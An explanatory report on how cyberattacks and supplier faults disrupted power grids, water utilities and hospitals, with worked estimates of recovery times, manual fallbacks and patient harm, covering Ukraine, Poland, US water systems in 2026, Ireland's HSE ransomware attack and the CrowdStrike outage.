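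Households and businesses bought hundreds of thousands of small generators in the first winter. These kept shops, clinics and pumps running, but the electricity was expensive and the exhaust fumes were dangerous. A small generator also cannot replace a district heating plant, which warms whole neighbourhoods through pipes. In January 2026 strikes left about 6,000 blocks of flats in Kyiv, roughly half the city's total, without heating in severe frost, and the mayor urged residents who could leave to do so for a time. Engineers had to drain the pipes in some buildings to keep them from freezing and bursting. After three years of practice, people coped well with several hours a day without light, but they still struggled when the heating failed for days.

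The evidence on health comes mostly from surveys of medical staff. Physicians for Human Rights and the Ukrainian Healthcare Center surveyed more than 2,000 health workers in 2024. About nine in ten had had power cuts at work because of the strikes, and about two-thirds said the cuts had affected medical procedures, for example by delaying operations or stopping laboratory tests. The survey can't show how many patients died as a result. Estimating excess deaths, as was done for Puerto Rico, would be very hard because millions of people have left, some areas are occupied, and the war kills people in many other ways.

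Morale held up better than the Russian campaign's planners presumably hoped. In October 2022, two weeks after the big strikes began, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that 86 percent of respondents wanted to keep fighting even if the bombardment of cities continued. The share who opposed any territorial concession fell from 85 percent in December 2022 to about half two years later. Casualties, mobilisation and doubts about foreign aid could each explain that fall, so it is weak evidence of the effect of power cuts. People may also tolerate more hardship when they blame an enemy than when they blame their own power company or a faulty AI system.

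### Poland, December 2025

On December 29, 2025, attackers hit more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They disabled controllers and communications equipment at the substations that connect the farms to the grid, damaging some of it beyond repair. Grid companies could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating and nobody lost power. At the heating plant, security software stopped a program meant to wipe the computers.

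CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, linked the attack to hackers who work for Russia's security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos pointed to the group behind the Ukrainian blackouts. CERT Polska also judged that the grid would have stayed stable even if all the farms had stopped. That judgment applies to one winter day in Poland. Grids differ in how much sudden loss they can take, and the margin could be much smaller on a sunny day with low demand. Attackers who can't break into a well-defended power station can look for dozens of small, unattended sites with similar equipment, as attackers did at American water systems in July 2026.

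### Restarting a test grid under attack

In 2015, Ukraine's crews were reconnecting parts of a grid that was still running elsewhere, so they did not have to restart the whole system from nothing while attackers falsified its instruments. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called RADICS (Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems) to find out whether anyone could do that. The programme cost $118 million, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *What Happens When Russian Hackers Come for the Electrical Grid*. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) describes seven exercises between 2017 and October 2020. Most took place on Plum Island, a government-owned island near New York, where engineers had built a small working grid disconnected from the public one.

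In the November 2018 exercise, two fictional power companies faced a blackout that had already lasted a month and had exhausted the batteries at power plants and substations. Crews had to start one generator, extend its power from substation to substation until it reached the other company, and then synchronise the two networks. They also had orders to keep one derelict building supplied whatever happened. Volunteers from real utilities worked alongside researchers who were testing new tools, while a team of hackers interfered. The building had inflatable tube figures on it, held upright by electric fans, so anyone looking at it could see whether it had power, and the hackers could not fake this remotely.

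The exercises usually began with failure. Hackers made a closed breaker appear open, which could lead crews to connect a district too early. They dimmed the screen on one device, and crews wasted time diagnosing equipment that was working. They also blocked a web page that operators used to check their components. CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats* reports that the hackers wiped data later in the 2018 exercise, forcing participants to rebuild many of their network settings. In another exercise, the grid collapsed again moments after crews restored power to key sites across the island.

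Suspicion sometimes led researchers to mistake normal grid activity for an attack. Experienced grid operators initially dismissed the computer specialists, and neither group understood the other's vocabulary. Brian Lynn, a trainer at PJM, the largest American grid operator, compared the work to repairing hurricane damage "while it's still on top of you".

Crews made progress by using information that did not pass through the compromised system. One team in 2018 assumed its computers were showing false information and sent people to operate switches by hand, as the Ukrainians had done (Sobczak (2018), in *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test*). Researchers added separate sensors and emergency communications, and crews learned to remove hostile software from each substation before connecting it to the rest.

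The cleaning has to be extremely thorough. Suppose crews have a 95 percent chance of removing everything harmful from a substation, and that success at one site does not depend on another. The chance that ten substations are all clean is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. For 50 substations, roughly the number hit in Ukraine in 2015, it is only 8 percent. If crews improve to 99 percent per site, the chances rise to 90 percent for ten substations and 61 percent for 50. Since crews will probably miss something in a large network, it makes sense to run small sections of the grid as separate islands for longer than engineers would after a storm, so that a hidden fault brings down one island rather than the whole grid. Spain's engineers joined the Duero and Basque islands just over five hours after the collapse. Engineers facing an attacker might have to wait days, and hospitals and phone masts would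 need enough backup power to last that long.

Engineers also need to know what the grid looks like without relying on a system that may be showing them false data. DARPA says that a utility that loses its control software can spend weeks building a model of its network by hand from incomplete data. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a prototype that builds the model in minutes on an ordinary laptop. It still needs correct measurements, so somebody has to collect readings that the attacker could not have changed.

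The exercises are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how long a real recovery would take. The test grid was tiny, and DARPA was evaluating tools it had paid for. Only 12 private organisations took part by the US government's count, or 15 utilities by Bloomberg Businessweek's. Lynn also worried that participants would lose their new skills once the programme ended. The US Department of Energy has since taken over the island for an annual exercise called Liberty Eclipse. Its latest five-day run had more than 300 people on site, according to *DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island* (Huffman, 2026). The United States has about 3,000 electric utilities, so a real blackout would be most crews' first experience of a control system that shows false information.

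## American water systems, July 2026: many small utilities attacked at once

The United States has about 151,000 public water systems, roughly fifty times its number of electric utilities, and most of them are small. On July 26 and 27, 2026, attackers targeted industrial controllers at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to The Hacker News (2026). They changed passwords and network addresses, so staff could no longer monitor or control the equipment. The towns that have described the attack publicly kept supplying water, mostly by operating equipment by hand.

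### The spread and the suspects

By July 30, utilities in at least seven states had reported similar incidents, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), by the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates American drinking water. Michigan reported attacks on nine systems. In early August, CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) raised the count to at least 12 states, citing unnamed sources.

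In the latest federal count, released at the end of August, CISA said it had seen attackers target more than 100 systems during July. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) treats these as 100 utilities. But CISA's wording, quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026), is "over 100 internet-exposed systems", and one utility can have many. The count also covers the whole month and includes systems that attackers targeted without disrupting, so the number of utilities that lost control of equipment may be well below 100. On the other hand, CISA can count only what it observed. McLaughlin's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, knew of victims outside the water sector.

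Iran is the main suspect. The United States had been at war with it since February 28, and federal agencies had updated their warning about Iranian attacks on controllers only days before the July attacks. US intelligence agencies quickly assessed that Iran was likely responsible for the Minnesota attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). President Trump dismissed the idea and blamed Minnesota's officials, while Governor Tim Walz blamed Iran. In late August, TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July* (2026) still described the attribution as uncertain. An October opinion article by Franklin Kramer and two colleagues, *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), treats Iranian responsibility as established, but the public evidence doesn't establish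 it. Minnesota's investigators found that the incidents were similar in timing and technology, but they did not determine whether one culprit was behind them all.

### Braham: two days of water and a 90-minute repair

On Monday morning, a water operator in Braham, a town of about 1,700 people north of Minneapolis, found that the pump at the treatment plant had stopped. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that the attackers had shut down the controls for both the well and the plant, which left the town with only the water in its tower. The city asked residents to use as little water as possible.

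Staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026). McLaughlin says workers took manual control of the pump and had water flowing again within a couple of hours. Both accounts can be right if staff started the pump by hand and then reloaded the controller.

The tower usually holds enough water for two days, so under the endurance rule the repair used about 3 percent of the time available. But the water starts to run down when the pump stops, not when somebody notices. The town avoids a dry tap if

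*d* + *r* < *b*

where *d* is the time before anyone notices, *r* is the repair time and *b* is the buffer. Suppose the pump had stopped 12 hours before the operator arrived, and the tower had been only half full. Braham would still have had 24 − 12 − 1.5 = 10.5 hours to spare.

Staff were sensible to ask residents to save water, because they did not yet know the repair would be short. A full tower lasts 96 hours if residents halve their use at once, but 72 if the city waits a day before asking them to.

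If the attack had ruined the controller and a replacement had taken a week, no amount of saving water would have been enough, and Braham would have depended entirely on running the pump by hand. Staff kept working by hand after the emergency ended. A week later, the plant was still disconnected from the internet, and the public works department's two employees had to be inside it to change anything, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). Mayor Nate George said that another employee or new security technology would strain the budget.

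### Plymouth: sixteen sites by hand

ASIS International reports that officials in Plymouth, a Minneapolis suburb of about 80,000 people, found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage lift stations, which pump sewage up to where it can flow downhill. They disconnected the controllers from the mobile network and ran the sites manually. The city said that communications were back by Tuesday afternoon and that the attack had not affected water levels or quality.

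Lift stations can need attention more urgently than water towers. A tower can keep supplying the water it holds, while a lift station can take in sewage until its collecting tank is full, after which the sewage backs up or overflows. If each tank takes two hours to fill, and a crew needs 20 minutes to drive to a station and pump it out, one crew could look after six stations. A utility with 14 stations would then need three crews for as long as the outage lasts. A float switch, which starts the pump when rising sewage lifts it, can keep a tank from overflowing without a controller or a crew.

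South St. Paul and Maple Plain also kept their services going after losing automated controls. Maple Plain declared a local emergency to support its response. More than 30 systems in one state could cope at once partly because each town's own staff took the first steps. If they had all needed outside specialists to get the water flowing, most would have had to wait.

### Lost pressure, flooding and boil-water notices

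Some utilities elsewhere fared worse. The FBI and EPA reported lost water pressure and flooding, but did not name the places or explain what had flooded. CISA (2026) reported boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations". In Clayton County, outside Atlanta, officials briefly told residents to boil their water after a pump station failed overnight. McLaughlin lists this failure among the incidents, along with outages in New Jersey and Michigan.

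A loss of water pressure can make tap water unsafe. Pipes leak, and the pressure inside pushes clean water out through the cracks. When the pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep in. Officials then usually tell people to boil their water until laboratory tests for bacteria come back clean. The tests take about a day, so an hour-long pump failure can leave a town without safe tap water for much longer.

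Minnesota's state IT agency said on Thursday, July 30, that no community in the state was asking residents to change their use of drinking water. That statement does not necessarily contradict these reports, because the FBI and CISA were describing the whole country and Braham's request had ended three days earlier. The agency also said that it counted a community as "impacted" when investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not the water service suffered.

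CISA said in late August that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, which is harder to reconcile with its own alert a month earlier. The statement may be fair for the country as a whole, since no large city lost its water. SecureWorld goes further and calls the attacks largely attempts at reconnaissance and access, which is inconsistent with the floods and boil-water notices.

The FBI and EPA found that the harm depended on whether a controller only monitored equipment or also ran it, on the controller's model and what it was used for, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. A town that loses a monitoring device has to send someone to check the water tower, but if it loses a pump controller and has no manual switch, it can't run the pump.

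### Why small utilities were exposed

The attackers looked for controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. Many were connected through mobile modems, which let one or two employees monitor a distant water tower without driving to it. Some had weak passwords, the factory password, or no password at all. CISA warned that operators, vendors or contractors may have installed modems that are not in any inventory and that routine security scans miss. It also found that the attackers had targeted utilities of all sizes.

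Small utilities often pay a contractor to set up their controls. When a contractor uses the same weak setup for many customers, an attacker who succeeds against one can repeat the method against the rest. The FBI and EPA noticed such similarities among the victims. A town would struggle to discover this common-mode weakness because it sees only its own system.

Old controllers are also slow to update. McLaughlin quotes Mike Searight, a former chief information officer for Waco, Texas, as saying that the manufacturer has to certify each fix and that some devices have no fix. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association never added remote technology to his wastewater system because securing it would have cost too much. His staff spend extra time every day as a result, but attackers had no remote equipment to reach.

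About 45,000 American water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, and many of them fall outside the EPA's authority. In 2023 the EPA tried to make cybersecurity part of existing inspections. Missouri, Arkansas, Iowa and some industry groups sued, and the EPA withdrew the rule, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026).

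In the same article, Joshua Corman of the Institute for Security and Technology says that less than half a percent of the sector is paying attention to cybersecurity. He bases this on the roughly 420 members of WaterISAC, which shares warnings about threats. This measure is harsh, because only about a third of the 151,000 systems serve homes all year, and 420 is a little over 0.8 percent of those. A utility can also protect itself without joining. Still, a warning that goes mainly to members will miss nearly all small towns.

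### What was proposed and what was funded

In August, Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Water Cyber Shield Act. *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026), from Schiff's office, lists $300 million for drinking water and $300 million for wastewater, which Kramer and colleagues describe as annual sums. The EPA would set minimum standards that vary with a system's size and risk, inspect a sample of systems each year and order corrections. Publicly owned systems would have to report attacks, which most do not have to do now. Small wastewater systems would be exempt from the new requirements.

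The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026), went to committee. It would only authorise the money, which Congress would have to provide separately. Divided equally among the roughly 50,000 systems that serve homes all year, $300 million comes to $6,000 each. That could pay for removing an exposed modem and setting proper passwords, but not for another employee in Braham. The bill therefore gives priority to smaller systems and those at greater risk.

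Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, proposed at least $3 billion over several years for an existing state and local grant programme. She wanted part of the money to replace old controls and pay for manual controls, physical safety devices and regular practice. These measures would help with more kinds of failure than security standards alone, because a manual switch is useful whether the controller failed because of an attack, a lightning strike or a bad update.

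Willson (2026) notes in *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* that Republicans and the industry have long opposed federal standards. But one industry group, the American Water Works Association, supports national minimum requirements and asked Congress for money after the attacks, according to Axios' *Cyberattacks expose U.S. water vulnerabilities* (2026). Mayor George complains that governments order towns to upgrade their systems without paying for the upgrades.

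The help already under way is much smaller. The federal government and Texas began a pilot in which security companies look for weaknesses at no charge to utilities. Volunteers from the hacking conference DEF CON work with rural systems, and their organisers launched a Water Watch Center in August to support more of them. Jake Braun, who helps lead that work, told NPR that charity cannot pay for it indefinitely. An EPA programme is giving $11.75 million to ten projects, but only midsize and large systems are eligible.

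### No evidence of AI, and what a quieter attack would look like

There is no public evidence that the attackers used AI in July. Wastewater Digest's *Federal agencies warn of active cyber threat to Siemens PLCs* reports a federal warning in August about AI-assisted scripts, but that warning concerned Siemens controllers, and the FBI had seen the July attacks only on two Rockwell models. The attackers also had little need for AI because they were exploiting weak passwords on exposed devices. They could still have used it to find targets or write scripts, and victims might not be able to tell.

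The July attacks were easy to notice because they locked staff out. If an attacker instead lowered the chlorine dose while the screen kept showing the normal figure, staff would have no reason to switch to manual operation. The July campaign may have included hidden changes too, because one organisation told the FBI that it had found differences in the programs running on its controllers at several sites. An attacker would need to know the particular plant to make a harmful change that stays hidden, and AI could help supply that knowledge.

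The simplest independent check is a hand sample. A worker fills a tube at a tap, adds a chemical that turns pink if chlorine is present, and measures the strength of the colour with a handheld meter. They should write the result on paper before looking at the screen, so that the expected figure does not influence them. Samples from the plant show whether treatment is working, and those from distant taps show whether the water is still protected when it reaches people.

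| What may be false | Independent check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine reading | Hand sample and portable meter | A change that comes and goes between samples |
| Amount of chemical added | Weighing the supply each day | Small changes |
| Water level in the tower | Mechanical pressure gauge at the base | Anything that happens between visits |
| Controller's program | Comparison with a protected copy | Changes older than the copy |

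Weighing the chemicals can reveal a wrong dose because the amount used should match the amount of water treated. A town that treats 600 cubic metres a day with 2 grams of chlorine per cubic metre should use 1.2 kilograms a day. If it used 2.4 kilograms and treated the normal amount of water, the dose has doubled, whatever the screen shows. The gauge on the tower can reveal a wrong water level because each metre of water adds about 9.8 kilopascals of pressure. If the screen shows a full tower but the gauge is 49 kilopascals below its full-tower reading, the water is five metres below the top.

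How long a change goes unnoticed depends on how often someone samples the water. With one sample a day, a lasting change goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average and 24 at most. If nobody samples between five o'clock on Friday afternoon and eight on Monday morning, it could go unnoticed for 63 hours, longer than Braham's tower can supply the town. Laboratory tests for bacteria are essential, but they are too slow to provide the first warning.

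Chris Hughes, who runs the water system in Cavendish, Vermont, said that poisoning water remotely might be difficult, but that an attacker might burst a pipe by making the pressure swing. A mechanical relief valve could prevent that, but a daily sample would not. Feeding the dosing pump from a small tank that staff refill each day can also limit the harm from a false chlorine dose, because an attacker can add no more than the tank holds between refills.

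Recovery would also take longer than it did in Braham, because staff would have to search the backup for the attacker's changes before restoring it, as the FBI and EPA advise. Staff also have to recognise a mismatch between the hand sample and the screen as a possible attack. Chlorine sensors often drift in normal use, so a worker who finds a mismatch may just recalibrate the sensor. Taking another hand sample and checking the chemical scale would take a few minutes. If both agree with the first sample, the worker should stop trusting the controller and run the dosing by hand.

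## Ireland's health service, 2021: hospitals without computers

On May 14, 2021, a ransomware attack cut off Ireland's public health service from most of its information about who its patients were, which medicines they took and what treatment they had already had. Ransomware encrypts files so that nobody can read them without a key, and the attackers then demand payment. Hospital staff need this information to treat patients, whereas a worker can run a water pump by hand without knowing much about what it did the day before.

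The Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's health service, had about 4,000 sites, 54 acute hospitals and 70,000 computers and other devices. Its board commissioned an independent review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), which found no earlier case of ransomware hitting an entire national health service.

### Eight weeks of warnings

On March 18 an HSE employee opened a spreadsheet attached to a fraudulent email, which let attackers into one computer. Antivirus software detected two well-known attack tools there on March 31, but the HSE had set it to record threats without blocking them. The attackers did little more until May 7, when they began moving into the HSE's servers and then into hospitals. The HSE had about 15 people in cybersecurity roles, most with a general IT background, and nobody watched the antivirus alerts around the clock.

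On May 10 one hospital asked its security contractor about some alerts, and the contractor replied that the risk was low because the antivirus software had dealt with the threat. Two days later another hospital warned the HSE directly. PwC doesn't name it, but the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) identifies it as Beaumont Hospital in Dublin. HSE staff investigated and concluded that the threat came from Beaumont, but the attackers had reached Beaumont from the HSE. On May 13 the HSE's antivirus supplier reported unresolved threats on at least 16 systems, and the security team asked colleagues to restart the servers.

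Beaumont and the Department of Health, which had also received a warning, called in outside specialists. Beaumont escaped the encryption and the department blocked nearly all of it. PwC thinks the HSE could probably have done the same. The HSE had the evidence, but no one with both the expertise to connect it and the authority to act.

### Switching everything off

The attackers started the encryption at about 1 a.m. on Friday, May 14, and the first hospital reported trouble at 2:50. Shortly after 5 a.m. the HSE decided to disconnect the national health network, and by 10 a.m. it had ordered all its systems off. The network had few internal barriers, so engineers could not shut down only the infected parts, and hospitals that the ransomware had not reached also lost their computers.

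HSE managers told PwC that the attackers had encrypted 80 percent of the IT environment. Investigators found encrypted files on more than 2,800 servers and 3,500 workstations. These counts are minimums, because the HSE had restored or rebuilt some machines before investigators could examine them. Still, 3,500 workstations are only 5 percent of the HSE's 70,000 devices, so the 80 percent is probably not a share of all computers. Many staff seem to have lost the use of their computers because of the shutdown or because the servers they depended on had failed.

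The shutdown also cut off email and networked telephones. The HSE had no central list of staff contact details and no offline copies of its network diagrams. Managers set up a crisis room in another organisation's offices, and the army later helped them organise the response. The ambulance service kept working normally. COVID-19 vaccination was disrupted for only a few hours because its booking system ran in the cloud, separately from the HSE's network.

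### Why the key did not end the crisis

The Irish government said on the first day that it would not pay the ransom. On May 20 the attackers posted a link to the decryption key anyway. The company leading the technical response confirmed the next day that the key worked and used it to build a more reliable decryption tool. Even with the tool, recovery took another four months.

| Date in 2021 | Servers decrypted | Hospital applications restored | Community applications restored |
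|---|---|---|---|
| June 14 | 47% | 48% | 40% |
| July 20 | 94% | 85% | 94% |
| August 17 | 100% | 95% | 98% |

By September 21 the HSE had restored 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. If hospital applications came back at a steady rate between the dates in the table, the loss up to August 17 was equivalent to about 38 days without any of them. That figure overstates the harm, because the HSE restored the most important applications first.

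The decryption key made files readable again, but the attackers might still have left themselves a way back in. From May 24, every computer had to pass security checks before it could rejoin the network. At least once, someone reconnected a suspect system before the specialists had cleared it.

It would have been safest to rebuild every system from untouched copies, but the HSE was not equipped to do this for thousands of servers. The attackers had encrypted some of the backups, staff made offline tape copies only occasionally, and the backup system was designed to restore one machine, not all of them at once. Engineers therefore rebuilt some systems but decrypted and cleaned most of them. This was quicker, but its safety depended on how thorough the checks were.

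The HSE had no complete list of its applications, so staff spent much of the first weeks working out who owned each one, which servers it needed and which hospital services depended on it. A few people held most of this knowledge, and other work had to wait for them. Email was especially troublesome. Some staff got their accounts back but found them empty, and the help desk received more than 38,000 requests about email, over half of them after July 20.

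PwC expects that without the decryption key, recovery would have taken considerably longer and the HSE would have lost some data permanently. The attackers had encrypted the data reversibly because they wanted money. An attacker who wants only disruption has no reason to keep a key, and no key would exist if a faulty AI system had overwritten the records.

### Working on paper

On the first day, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services. Emergency care continued, but staff often did not know which non-emergency patients to expect. One hospital could not see any of its appointments and relied on patients to bring their appointment letters. Others used websites and the news to ask patients to call before coming in.

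Staff gave patients temporary record numbers, which they later had to match with the permanent ones. Patients' information also stopped passing from one service to the next. In one case, a surgeon telephoned a family doctor to ask where a patient was, although the patient had already had the operation.

To order a blood test, a doctor or nurse filled in a form and someone carried it to the laboratory. Staff there typed the details into the analyser, and someone carried the result back. For scans, radiology departments printed film or copied images to CDs. Laboratory tests and imaging were among the services that slowed most, and this delayed much other care because doctors need the results to choose a treatment.

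Each time someone copies a name or number by hand, they may get it wrong. If staff copy a test's details four times and each copy has a 99.5 percent chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 0.995⁴, or about 98 percent, so about 20 in every 1,000 tests contain a mistake. A doctor may question a wrong result if it looks odd enough, but a correct result filed under the wrong name often looks normal.

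Staff also lost the automatic checks that catch such mistakes. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries. Hospitals under attack reported specimens with the wrong names, missed injuries and incomplete medication histories. If staff did not record an allergy at admission, they were unlikely to discover it later on the ward.

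### Radiotherapy from memory

Radiotherapy was hit hardest. Patients receive it in small doses, usually one each weekday, and the treatment machine needs a detailed plan from a computer. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* (Flavin, O'Toole and colleagues, 2022) reports that all five public centres stopped, interrupting the treatment of 513 patients. The centres could not look up who these patients were, how to reach them or how many doses they had received.

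Staff appealed through the national media for patients to call, and asked those who did how many sessions they had completed. They also asked family doctors for copies of hospital letters and searched confidential waste bins for discarded notes. Private hospitals, whose systems were unaffected, took the most urgent patients but had to scan them again and draw up new treatment plans. *A resilient workforce* (Moore, Khurshid and colleagues, 2023), a study based on focus groups with 36 health workers, quotes one participant who recalled reconstructing very high-dose treatments when "we literally had only our memories to rely on".

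*Compensation for radiotherapy treatment interruptions due to a cyberattack* explains that a tumour can regrow between doses, which makes a gap in treatment more dangerous for some cancers than others. The most urgent patients in Dublin waited one to three working days. The median wait in Cork and Galway was six working days, and the longest in Cork was 17. All five centres were treating patients again by May 30.

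To catch up, the centres treated patients six days a week. Suppose a patient misses six sessions of 2 gray each (the gray is the unit of radiation dose), and tumour regrowth cancels 0.7 gray for each day the course runs late. If the patient has three weeks of treatment left, Saturday sessions recover three of the six days. The course still ends three days late, so the patient loses 2.1 gray, which one extra session roughly replaces. A patient with only one week left recovers one day and still needs 3.5 gray. These numbers are illustrative, but Flavin and colleagues also found that many patients needed about 2 gray more, and that it was harder to make up the loss for patients near the end of their course.

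Some of the disruption lasted much longer. The radiotherapy centres waited four months for reliable access to the imaging system and five for remote access to their computers. In the autumn, Moore's participants were still worried about patients nobody had followed up.

### Who could still work without a computer

The attack did less damage to HSE services that had not yet been digitised. Community services that still used paper records told Moore's team that the effect was "negligible". Chemotherapy mostly continued because Ireland had not yet introduced electronic prescribing for it nationally. The maternity hospitals that had moved to electronic records had planned for short outages, and they lost access to many patients' histories. Backups in some services held only 7 to 15 days of basic information, which soon went out of date.

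Working on paper succeeded largely because some staff remembered how to do it. Many of their colleagues had only ever worked with computers, so older staff designed forms and taught the others to fill them in. Decisions also moved to the wards, where people could try an idea in the morning and change it by the evening. Arrangements left over from the pandemic helped too, including a contract to use private hospitals and a national radiotherapy team that already met regularly.

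These advantages will not last without effort, because experienced staff retire and each new electronic system removes more paper records. Straw and colleagues cite research in which junior doctors trained entirely on digital systems struggled to switch to paper. Training can preserve the skill, but staff also need patient information to work from. Flavin and colleagues recommend keeping a list of current patients and their treatments on a separate computer. If radiotherapy staff had printed such a list every evening, they would not have had to search the bins.

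Working on paper is exhausting even when it succeeds. Some of Moore's participants worked 16-hour days, and they found the attack more stressful than the pandemic before it. The study was small and left out national managers and IT staff, so it can't show how typical this was. It does suggest that hospitals cannot count on staff to keep up extraordinary effort for months.

### Do patients die?

There is no reliable estimate of how many patients, if any, died because of the Irish attack. Moore and colleagues report no evidence that care immediately after the attack had harmed patients, but PwC found too little data to measure the effect. Staff had a backlog of handwritten records, and COVID-19 was disrupting care at the same time. The attack had also damaged the records researchers needed to measure its effects, as Hurricane Maria had in Puerto Rico.

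The best evidence on deaths comes from the United States. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, linked a database of ransomware attacks on hospitals from 2016 to 2021 to payment records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. They compared hospitals under attack with hospitals that attackers would hit at least five weeks later. In simplified form, the calculation is

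effect = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀)

where *A* is the outcome at the attacked hospitals, *C* is the outcome at the comparison hospitals, and 0 and 1 stand for before and during the attack. Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups, such as a bad flu season.

The number of patients hospitals treated fell by 17 to 24 percent in the first week of a ransomware attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38 percent. If 3 in 100 of these patients normally died, about 4 in 100 would die during an attack.

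The researchers studied patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, because an attack can change who is admitted afterwards. Ambulances take many new patients elsewhere, and those who still arrive may be more or less ill than usual, so a rise in deaths among them could reflect how ill they were on arrival rather than worse care. Studying earlier admissions mostly avoids this problem, but transfers can still distort the death rate. If staff move healthier patients to other hospitals, the death rate among those who remain rises even if nobody gets worse care. If they move the sickest, some deaths happen elsewhere and the rate looks too low.

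Attackers also do not choose hospitals at random. Hospitals with old computers and little money may be easier to break into, and may have higher death rates anyway. Comparing attacked hospitals with ones that were attacked later removes much of this bias, because the later victims probably had similar weaknesses. But the comparison can't show whether an attack would raise death rates as much at a better-prepared hospital.

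The numbers are also small. Straw and colleagues cite the study's estimate of 69 to 76 additional deaths among Medicare patients, about one a month. If these are the same patients as in the percentage estimate, about 200 would have died without an attack. That is enough deaths to make a real effect likely, but too few to conclude much about particular illnesses or kinds of hospital. The estimate leaves out younger patients, and people who died because an ambulance had to take them further.

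### Hospitals next door

When a cyberattack disrupts one hospital, its patients can overload others nearby. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two emergency departments near a San Diego hospital group that was under attack for a month. Visits rose 15 percent, from 6,114 in the four weeks before the attack to 7,039 in the four weeks after it began, then fell to 6,704 in the next four. More ambulances arrived, patients waited longer, and more left without seeing a doctor.

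Visits were still 10 percent above the starting level in the last period. The disruption may have lingered, or visits may have been rising for another reason, such as patients returning to hospitals as the pandemic eased. The study can't separate the two because it covers only one attack and has no unaffected city for comparison. However, Straw and colleagues cite work by Abouk and Powell that found the same pattern more widely, with fewer emergency visits at attacked hospitals and more at those nearby.

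Another study in the review, by Pham and colleagues, looked at people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. At hospitals near one under attack, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent. But one survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5 percent, so different outcomes for a few patients could change the figure greatly. A fall is plausible because minutes matter in a cardiac arrest, but its size is not a reliable guide to other attacks.

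Rural patients may be in greater danger, because attacked rural hospitals were four to seven times as far from the nearest unaffected hospital as attacked urban ones were. If an attack or a shared fault stopped every hospital in a region, city patients would also be far from a working hospital. The American estimates may be too low for a failure on that scale, because they come from attacks in which most neighbouring hospitals still worked.

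Zhao and colleagues, however, found no difference in deaths or length of stay between years with and without a ransomware attack. This does not contradict Neprash's team, because yearly figures could hide the effect of a few bad weeks. Hospitals also often record safety incidents on the same computers that the attack has disabled, so some incidents may go unrecorded. Straw and colleagues tried to fill this gap with Reddit posts, which supplied 184 of the 316 harms in their database. The posts suggest problems to investigate, such as failed door locks and patient alarms, but nobody checked them against medical records, so they can't show how often patients come to harm.

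### The London laboratory attack

In June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for several large London hospitals. The hospitals' buildings and staff were unaffected, but the hospitals could no longer get most blood tests done quickly. Laboratories normally check a patient's blood group before a transfusion. Without fast checks, doctors relied on type O blood, which is safe for most patients, and national supplies ran short. Straw and colleagues cite reports of 170 cases of patient harm from cancelled transfusions and operations, and one confirmed death.

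King's College Hospital announced the death in June 2025, a year after the attack. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. In an earlier case in Germany, in 2020, news reports blamed ransomware for the death of a woman whose ambulance had to go to a more distant hospital, but prosecutors later concluded that she would probably have died anyway.

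## CrowdStrike 2024 and Microsoft 2026: one supplier fails everywhere

A supplier's mistake can shut down computers at far more organisations at once than the criminal attack on the Irish hospitals did. On July 19, 2024, a faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. On November 12, 2026, a defect in Microsoft's servers cut off email in more than 70 countries for about 24 hours. Both were common-mode failures caused by a shared supplier.

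### The file that crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's software monitors computers for signs of an attack. To keep up with new attack methods, the company regularly sends it small files of detection rules. The file it released at 04:09 UTC on July 19 used 21 pieces of information, but the program on customers' computers supplied a list of only 20. When the program looked for the 21st, it tried to read memory past the end of the list.

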